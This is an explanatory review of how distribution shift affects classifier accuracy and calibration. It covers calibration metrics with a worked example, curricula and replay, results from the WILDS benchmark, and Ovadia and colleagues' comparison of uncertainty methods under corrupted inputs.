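# Accuracy and calibration under distribution shift, and whether curricula or replay change them

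## Calibration, distribution shift, curricula and replay

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, and assigns a probability to each of several possible labels. The label with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Developers usually test a classifier on in-distribution (ID) data, which are new cases from the same source as the training examples. In use, the data often come from a different source, such as a new hospital or the same hospital two years later. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and data from the changed source out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

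Distribution shift can lower a model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. It can also worsen calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Many remedies change the model or the loss it is trained to minimize. Curricula and replay change only the schedule of training examples. A curriculum starts with easy examples, while replay mixes old examples with new ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether such schedules help under shift.

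### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, $p(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Lighting is a common cause, according to *Ego4OOD* (2026), which presents a benchmark of first-person video. For example, a model might learn to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs and then have to label photographs taken at night. The inputs look different, but the correct labels for the animals don't change.

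Other terms describe which groups the data come from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world shifts, treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital, one camera or one user:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of data within domain $d$, and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the whole. Domain generalization is the task of predicting well when the training and test domains do not overlap, as when a tumour detector trained on data from a few hospitals is used at another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the shares change. An example is a speech recognizer trained on recordings with few speakers of some dialect, then used in a region where most people speak it.

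Subpopulation shift can lower accuracy a lot without any new kind of input. Suppose the recognizer gets 95% of words right for the majority, who supply 90% of the recordings, and 55% for everyone else. Its average accuracy is 91%. If the two groups become equally common, the average drops to 75%, even though the model and its accuracy on each group are unchanged. Researchers therefore often report accuracy on the worst group as well. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training for such groups, points out that average training accuracy hides failures on rare ones.

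The categories overlap, and real cases often don't fit neatly into one. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a model for predicting sepsis that moves to a second hospital. The inputs look different there, so investigators try a standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones. It barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors. The same patient produces different readings, and the old relation between readings and sepsis no longer holds. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is called concept shift, and Butler and colleagues consider combined shifts more common than not in healthcare. The distinction matters for any claim about training schedules because, under concept shift, even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would now make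 mistakes, whatever the order of its training examples.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8: 80 of them should be right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

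where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The definition concerns groups of predictions. A single prediction at 0.8 turns out right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether 0.8 was the proper number.

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model departs from this ideal. One sorts the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

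$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For a yes/no event, with $p_i$ the predicted probability and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

With several classes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all the class probabilities. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that the original version ranges from 0 to 2, while the modern version divides by the number of classes and ranges from 0 to 1. Brier scores from two papers may therefore be on different scales.

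The score is most informative in pieces. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the split for yes/no events:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{E[(p - \pi(p))^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{E[(\pi(p) - \bar{\pi})^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{\pi}(1 - \bar{\pi})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\pi(p)$ is how often the event happens when the forecast is $p$, and $\bar{\pi}$ is how often it happens overall, or the base rate. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is higher when forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the data and is largest when the event happens half the time. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the decomposition to outcomes with more than two classes. In practice, estimating these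 terms usually requires binning the forecasts, because a neural network rarely produces exactly the same probability twice.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the usual training loss for classifiers, and it doubles as a test measure. It averages minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

### What each measure misses

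A model can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between any of its inputs. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes ten animal pictures, seven of them cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on these pictures but useless for identifying cats. Its resolution is zero, which worsens its Brier score but doesn't affect its ECE.

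Binning can also hide errors. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8. Half of its predictions have confidence 0.65 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.75 and are right 65% of the time. Each half's confidence is off by 0.10, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the measured gap is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this kind of cancellation. Overall, though, the usual estimate tends to overstate calibration error, according to *V-ECE* (2026). The result also depends on the number of bins, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little. The common form of ECE uses only the top label's probability, so it doesn't measure how the model spreads the rest.

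The base-rate trick doesn't work on the Brier score or NLL because both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). But each score mixes calibration with discrimination. Siegert constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of case, with true probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.55. The forecaster gets five of them exactly right but gives 1 instead of 0.55 for the sixth. This error makes reliability (0.034) larger than resolution (0.029), so a constant forecast of 30% earns a better Brier score, even though the flawed forecasts rank the cases perfectly.

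The Brier score also barely changes between very small probabilities. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98, and after a forecast of 0.0001 it is 0.9998. NLL rises from 4.6 to 9.2 between these forecasts and becomes infinite at zero. A single confident mistake can therefore dominate the average NLL, and Lane points out that the mistake may be in the label. NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to NLL.

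### A worked example

A hypothetical model makes 1,000 predictions on test cases from before a shift. It makes 600 at confidence 0.95, of which 570 are right, and 400 at 0.70, of which 280 are right. Its overall accuracy is 85%. Accuracy in each group equals the model's confidence (570/600 = 0.95 and 280/400 = 0.70), so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

After the shift, the same model makes 500 predictions at 0.95, of which 350 are right, and 500 at 0.70, of which 250 are right. Accuracy falls to 60%. The gaps are now 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and each group holds half the cases:

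$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.225$$

A less confident model could make the same predictions on the shifted cases, but with confidences of 0.70 and 0.50. Its accuracy would also be 60%, and its ECE would be 0. The table adds the other measures, for which the yes/no event is "the prediction was right".

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | NLL |
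|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shift | 85% | 0 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.128 | 0.36 |
| After shift, original model | 60% | 0.225 | 0.281 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.86 |
| After shift, cautious model | 60% | 0 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.65 |

The two models have the same accuracy after the shift, but they would serve a user differently. Someone who accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.9 without checking it would accept 500 answers from the original model, 150 of them wrong, and none from the cautious one. The Brier score doubles between the first row and the last, although calibration is perfect in both, because the cases have become harder to get right. A worse Brier score or NLL on shifted data therefore doesn't prove that calibration is worse.

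Temperature scaling is the standard repair for miscalibration: it divides a trained network's logits, the raw class scores behind its probabilities, by a single positive number $T$, which developers choose to minimize NLL on held-out labelled data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, but the order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays exactly the same. With it, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves every prediction intact. The catch is the held-out data. In the worked example, data from before the shift would give $T = 1$, since the model was already calibrated there, and the later error of 0.225 would remain, a failure that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) observed on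 real networks in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

### Curricula

Standard training draws examples at random from the full training set. A curriculum restricts the draw. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe the common recipe, which comes down to three steps:

1. Score each training example for difficulty, for instance by the loss of a reference model that has already trained on the same data.
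2. Rank the examples from easy to hard. The reverse ranking gives an anti-curriculum.
3. Pace the training. A pacing function $g(t)$ sets how many examples are available at step $t$, and each training batch comes at random from the first $g(t)$ in the ranking.

With 50,000 examples, a linear pacing function might start with the easiest 10,000 and reach the full set after 80% of training. After 40% of training, the easiest 30,000 would be available.

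An easy-first schedule could plausibly affect confidence. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. An easy-first schedule gives the easy examples extra passes, which might increase the network's confidence further. It might equally give the network a better start on the hard examples, so the direction of the effect is unclear from this argument.

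### Replay

Replay addresses a problem in continual learning, where one model trains on a sequence of tasks or time periods. A hospital might update its model every January with the past year's records. Each update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the new records, and nothing in those records penalizes damage to what the weights encoded before. Accuracy on the older material can collapse as a result, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Replay counters it by keeping some of the old material in the training stream:

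1. Keep a buffer, a store of limited size for earlier examples.
2. Choose a sampling rule for what enters the buffer and what comes out. Under reservoir sampling, for example, every example so far has the same chance of being in the buffer.
3. Set a mixing ratio. At 25%, a batch of 64 would hold 16 stored examples and 48 new ones.

Replay is meant to protect performance on old data, so it should help under distribution shift when the new data resemble the old, as when next year's patients are similar to those of three years ago. If the shifted data are unlike anything in the replay buffer, replay's value depends on whether training on a more varied stream makes a model perform better on unfamiliar data in general.

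### What a direct test needs

Testing whether a schedule changes accuracy or calibration under shift requires training runs that use the same model, examples and number of training steps, and differ only in schedule. A curriculum both reorders the examples and shrinks the training set early on, and either change could produce a gain. Wu and colleagues separated these effects by applying the same pacing functions to examples in random order. Replay gives old examples extra passes, so the comparison run should include the same extra passes at another time, such as before the new data arrive.

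The test set has to come from a shifted source, and the experimenter must not use it to choose the pacing function, the mixing ratio or the stopping point. The experimenter should also report in-distribution results, to show whether a schedule helps specifically under shift or improves the model everywhere. Calibration needs a measure separate from accuracy, either ECE with the same bins for every run or the reliability part of the Brier score. Reporting this measure before and after temperature scaling would show whether the schedule improves calibration in ways that a single-parameter correction does not.

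Several random seeds are also necessary. The seed sets a network's starting weights and the random draws during training, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds give different results. Wu and colleagues trained every configuration for 35,200 steps with three seeds. The best of 180 pacing functions will look good by chance alone, so one of their baselines was the best of 180 groups of three ordinary runs. They measured accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. A direct test would keep that design, replace the test images with shifted ones and measure calibration as well as accuracy.

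## WILDS: real-world shifts that average accuracy hides

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets that tests models on data collected from different sources, rather than on ordinary images that have been blurred or recoloured. Koh and colleagues built it because robustness to artificial changes doesn't always carry over to real ones. They cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

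### How the benchmark is built

The datasets include wildlife photographs, microscope images, molecules, online comments and computer code. Koh and colleagues chose them with specialists in each field, and each dataset had to meet three conditions. The shift had to lower the performance of standard models substantially. The split between training and test data and the measure of success had to reflect a realistic use. The training data had to come from several domains, so that an algorithm could in principle learn what stays the same between them. Each example has a domain label, which algorithms may use during training. The number of domains ranges from 5 hospitals to 120,084 groups of structurally similar molecules.

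Most of the datasets also have an OOD validation set, drawn from a source used for neither training nor testing. In the wildlife dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras. Developers can use the validation set to choose a learning rate or a stopping point without using the test data. For the standard models, this gave OOD results at least as good as choosing settings on in-distribution data. Earlier work on another benchmark, DomainBed, had found the opposite. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because DomainBed has fewer domains, and these can be as different as cartoons and photographs.

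Because of the first condition, the ten WILDS datasets are all examples of harmful shifts, so they can't be used to estimate how often a real shift does harm. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts that did little damage. On a large set of driving images, a model that listed the types of object in view did about equally well across changes of weather, time and location. Many of the shifts they tried in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops in performance.

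### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Camelyon17 tests whether a tumour detector works at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The images come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into small square patches, and the model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Half of the patches do, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches and a fourth supplies the validation set. The 85,054 test patches come from the fifth hospital, whose patches look the most distinctive. The images probably vary between hospitals mainly because laboratories differ in how they stain tissue to make its structure visible.

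Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

Test accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across seeds, about twice that of validation accuracy. Some runs did well at every hospital, but nothing in the training or validation results reliably identified them. If researchers compared two curriculum or replay schedules on Camelyon17 using three seeds each, the difference in average accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a gain of that size could easily be luck. Koh and colleagues ask researchers to submit results from ten seeds for this dataset.

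The lower accuracy at the fifth hospital seems to come at least partly from the shift between hospitals, not just from slides that are harder to read. Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the runs varied even more than before. One extra slide should not have helped so much if the slides were merely hard.

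### CivilComments: groups too small to move the average

CivilComments contains 448,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowdworkers also marked whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. All eight occur in the training data, so this is a subpopulation shift. A classifier may learn to associate the mention of an identity with toxicity and then flag harmless comments.

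Koh and colleagues separate toxic from non-toxic comments for each identity, which gives 16 overlapping groups. The official score is the lowest accuracy in any group. Splitting by toxicity shows when a model has the same accuracy on two identities but wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses abusive comments about the other.

A standard model classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Toxic comments that mention other religions were among the hardest, with an accuracy of 57.4%. They make up only 520 of the 133,782 test comments, so getting them all wrong would lower the model's average accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

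Much of the gap arose because toxic comments are a minority of the training data and the model did worse on them generally. When Koh and colleagues drew toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%. Like a curriculum or replay, this balanced sampling changes how often the model sees each example, but its proportions stay fixed throughout training.

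The remaining gap is harder to interpret. Crowdworkers may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would make those labels noisier and lower any model's score. Training a separate model on each group could test this, but the groups are too small. Comments that mention Black identity, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

Scores for small groups also vary by chance. In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts the star rating of a product review, and the test reviews come from users who are not in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the user at the tenth percentile it was 53.8%. If the model were exactly 71.9% accurate for everyone and each user had written 50 test reviews, chance alone would put the tenth-percentile user at about 64%. The shift to new users does not explain the gap either, since Koh and colleagues found similar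 disparities among users whose reviews were in the training data. Chance has a larger effect on the scores for the wildlife cameras, because some of them took only a handful of the test photographs. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), a paper on training for unseen domains, therefore averages accuracy over the locations with at least 50 images instead of reporting the worst one.

### FMoW: Africa after 2016

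FMoW (Functional Map of the World) combines a shift over time with a shift between regions. The model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. Both sets cover five regions, but there are far fewer images of Africa and Oceania than of the others. The official score is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate.

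| Accuracy of the standard model | Asia | Europe | Africa | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New locations, 2002–2013 | 58.9% | 58.4% | 69.1% | 61.4% | 69.9% |
| New locations, 2016–2018 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% | 55.7% | 59.1% |

Africa was one of the two best regions on images from the training years, but the worst by 23 points on later images. Comparing regions on data from the training years would not have revealed this gap, and neither would the overall average, which fell from 59.7% to 53.0%.

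Oceania also has few training images, but its accuracy held up much better than Africa's, so a shortage of images can't fully explain Africa's result. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and roads in Oceania resemble those in the regions with more data, whereas Africa is more distinct and may have changed more over the period. Accuracy declined gradually, without the sharp change that would suggest the new satellite sensor introduced in 2014 was responsible.

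When half of the training images were recent ones, from 2013 to 2018, and the total number stayed the same, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. In practice, a developer would have to collect and label new images each year. Wild-Time, a later benchmark, tests replay in this situation.

### Choosing a fair comparison

The table gives the official results for standard training on all ten datasets. Researchers call this method empirical risk minimization (ERM) because it minimizes the average loss over the training set. Higher is better for every measure, and all are percentages except the correlation in PovertyMap. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Average precision measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones.

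| Dataset and what changes | Measure | ID | OOD | Gap | ID comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | Train-to-train |
| Camelyon17: hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | Train-to-train |
| RxRx1: laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | Mixed-to-test |
| OGB-MolPCBA: molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | Random split |
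| GlobalWheat: countries | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | Mixed-to-test |
| CivilComments: identities mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | Average |
| FMoW: years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | Mixed-to-test |
| PovertyMap: countries | Correlation with measured wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Mixed-to-test |
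| Amazon: users | Tenth-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | Average |
| Py150: code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | Train-to-train |

The last column matters because "in-distribution performance" can mean several things. The usual choice is train-to-train, which means training a model on the training sources and testing it on new cases from those sources. The ID and OOD scores then come from different test data, which may differ in difficulty. In GlobalWheat, for example, a model must find wheat heads in overhead photographs. It trains on fields in Europe and is tested on fields in North America and Australia. Heads are harder to tell apart where the plants grow close together, so accuracy might be lower in some regions even for a model trained there.

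The mixed-to-test comparison holds the test data fixed. Koh and colleagues replace some of the training examples with examples from the test source, train a second model on this mixture, and evaluate both models on the same remaining test data. They use it for RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap. If $A(S \to T)$ is the accuracy of a model that trains on $S$ and is tested on $T$, the usual gap splits into two parts:

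$$A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \underbrace{A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{mixed} \to \text{test})}_{\text{roughly, difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(\text{mixed} \to \text{test}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

For FMoW's worst region, the usual gap of 26.0 points splits into 9.7 and 16.3, so the usual comparison overstates the effect of the shift by 9.7 points. GlobalWheat's gap likewise falls from 25.9 points to 13.7. The usual comparison can also understate the effect, as it does in RxRx1, where a model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in an image received. The usual gap there is 6.0 points, which splits into −3.9 and 9.9. The held-out images from the training batches contain a slightly larger share of a rare cell type on which the model does badly, which lowers the ID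 score and hides part of the drop caused by the shift.

Mixed-to-test can understate the shift, because the second model has to fit both sources at once and may do worse on the test source than a model trained on that source alone. It also uses up labelled test data. Koh and colleagues could spare only one slide in Camelyon17, so the official figure there remains train-to-train. In iWildCam and Py150, they randomly assigned many cameras and repositories to the training and test sets, so the two sets should be about equally difficult and the simpler train-to-train comparison is adequate.

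An experiment on curricula or replay can avoid part of this problem by testing two schedules on the same shifted test set. The difficulty is then the same for both, so their OOD scores can be compared fairly. A claim that one schedule narrows the gap between ID and OOD performance is less secure, because that gap still depends on the choice of ID data.

### A disparity that shift did not cause

Large differences between groups can exist without any distribution shift. Koh and colleagues found an example in New York police records of pedestrian stops under the "stop-and-frisk" policy, which they oppose as racially discriminatory. The model predicted whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. They trained it on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012.

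The researchers set a threshold at which the model found 60% of all the weapons, then measured its precision, the share of people it flagged who were armed. Precision was 36.2% for White pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. A model trained only on Black pedestrians, with the same number of training examples, did no better for them, with a precision of 13.1%. This suggests that the low precision was not caused by too little training data about Black pedestrians. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, did not improve precision there either.

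More than 90% of the stops involved Black or Hispanic people, so the groups with the worst results also made up most of the data. Koh and colleagues think the records may be noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Precision also tends to be lower where weapons are rarer, and the Black people whom police stopped on this suspicion were five times less likely to have a weapon than the White people they stopped. A different training schedule is unlikely to fix either problem. The researchers left the data out of WILDS.

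### Training methods that use the domain labels

Koh and colleagues also tested three algorithms designed to make models more robust. CORAL adds a penalty when the averages or covariances of the network's internal features differ between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimization) adds a penalty when the best final classifier for those features differs between domains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss.

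| OOD score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

Standard training did as well as or better than the alternatives on almost every dataset. CORAL's small lead on iWildCam is close in size to the variation between runs. On the molecule data, CORAL and IRM fitted even the training set poorly, and on several datasets the tuning procedure selected the weakest penalty available.

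CivilComments is the exception, with 70.0% for Group DRO against 56.0% for ERM. But sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often gave 69.2%, and the 0.8-point difference from Group DRO is well within the variation between runs. The gains from CORAL and IRM also come from balanced sampling, since both implementations drew equally from each group before adding their penalties. Rebalanced training is therefore a harder baseline than ERM for new methods to beat on this dataset.

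### Scores in 2025 and 2026

These baselines date from 2021. Version 2.0 of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so newer scores can be compared directly with the old ones.

Standard training still generalizes poorly on Camelyon17. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network of the same design, again trained from scratch, was 96.6% accurate at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the other two.

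Large pre-trained models do better. Most of the recent tests use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a large collection of images and captions. In *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept CLIP fixed and trained a smaller network beside it. Their system adapts to each new domain using 16 unlabelled images before making predictions there. They also list results for FLYP, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP without this adaptation step.

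| OOD score | Camelyon17 | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region | FMoW, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2021 | 70.3 | 31.0 | 32.3 | 53.0 |
| Smaller CLIP with adaptation | 94.2 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| Larger CLIP, fine-tuned with FLYP | – | 41.9 | 46.0 | 63.3 |
| Larger CLIP with adaptation | 96.1 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 61.4 |

On Camelyon17, the best accuracy at the unseen hospital now exceeds the 2021 model's accuracy at its own training hospitals. Pre-training may not account for most of the improvement. Chi and colleagues list a convolutional network that adapts to the new hospital without CLIP and reaches 92.4%, while the larger CLIP model with no task-specific training reaches only 64.2%.

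Results on FMoW have improved less. The gap between average and worst-region accuracy was 20.7 points in 2021, and is now 17.3 points with FLYP and 14.7 with the larger adapted model. Accuracy in the worst region has risen by about 14 points, but much of that gain came from models that are better in general.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report both ID and OOD scores for models that were not adapted to the test domain. On iWildCam, ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller CLIP model gave a macro F1 of 47.2 on familiar cameras and 35.6 on new ones. In 2021 the scores were 47.0 and 31.0, so the gain was mainly on new cameras. Their method, which limits how far fine-tuning can change CLIP's internal features, raised the scores to 49.6 and 38.1, still a gap of more than 11 points.

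CLIP dates from 2021, so these studies don't show what the strongest models of 2026 would achieve. They also cover only images, so separate tests are needed to show whether large language models have narrowed the gaps between groups in CivilComments or between users in Amazon.

None of the official WILDS metrics evaluates a model's confidence. A hospital would want to know whether the tumour detector's mistakes came with low confidence, because a pathologist could then check those patches. But Koh and colleagues cite evidence that letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can make its results on minority groups even worse. Later work has measured calibration on some of the same data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, and *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer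 Histopathology* (2026) applies a pre-trained pathology model to Camelyon17.

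## Ovadia et al. 2019: confidence under increasing shift

A drop in accuracy under shift would be less dangerous if a classifier's confidence dropped too, because users could then tell that its predictions were less reliable. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether this happens with seven methods of estimating confidence. They applied increasingly strong shifts to the test data and measured each method's accuracy and calibration at every strength.

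### The seven methods

The methods differ in how they arrive at a probability for each class.

- Plain softmax is the ordinary output of one network. Softmax is the function that turns its logits into probabilities.
- Temperature scaling corrects the same network's confidence with one temperature, which the researchers fitted on held-out data from before the shift.
- Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units. Developers normally do this only during training. Here it continues at prediction time, and the method averages many passes through the network, 128 of them for the CIFAR-10 images.
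- A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, here ten, that start from different random weights and train on the same full dataset.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It then draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI apply these two techniques only to the network's final layer, which makes them much cheaper.

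An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one network, while temperature scaling needs almost no extra. On most datasets, the researchers tuned each method's settings, such as its learning rate, to minimize negative log-likelihood (NLL) on unshifted validation data.

### The data and the shifts

| Data | Task | Shifted inputs | Foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | Digits rotated or moved sideways | Letters |
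| CIFAR-10 | Sort small photographs into 10 classes | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | House numbers (SVHN) |
| ImageNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | Sort posts into 10 topics | Posts on 10 other topics | Sentences from another collection |
| Criteo | Predict clicks on online adverts | Random replacement of categories | – |
| Bacterial DNA | Sort sequences into 10 classes | – | Sequences from 60 other classes |

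The image corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, leave the correct label unchanged. There are 16 types at five intensities, so each image test set has 80 corrupted versions, and the researchers could calculate accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on every one. Foreign inputs have no correct label among the model's classes. For example, a house number is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 objects, so the best the model can do is be unsure. The same is true of the "shifted" newsgroup posts, whose topics are not among the ten the model can choose from.

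### Calibration error on corrupted images

The table shows the quartiles of ECE over the 80 corrupted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the 75th percentile.

| ECE | CIFAR-10, 25th | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, 25th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
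| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Temperature scaling cut the plain network's median error on CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049. It helped much less on the harder corruptions, where the 75th percentile was still 0.180, compared with 0.110 for ensembles. On ImageNet, the ensembles' 75th percentile was 0.053, about half the plain network's median.

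On CIFAR-10, the ensembles' advantage came from the severe corruptions, where the other methods deteriorated faster. On the mildest quarter of corruptions, temperature scaling and dropout were both better calibrated than ensembles. Dropout's median calibration error was also slightly lower than the ensembles'. The last-layer methods were little better than plain softmax on CIFAR-10 and sometimes worse.

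Accuracy also fell for every method as the corruptions grew stronger, and ensembles stayed the most accurate. Their median Brier score on CIFAR-10 (on the 0-to-2 scale) was 0.299, compared with 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for plain softmax. Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class, so its whole improvement came from better confidence. Some of the ensembles' improvement came from higher accuracy.

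In a replication, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*) trained a slightly different network on CIFAR-10 and tested it at the highest corruption intensity. A single network was 55.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.323, and an ensemble was 57.5% accurate with an ECE of 0.206. The accuracies are close, but the single network's ECE is more than 50% higher. If all of that calibration error came from overconfidence, the network's average confidence was about 88%.

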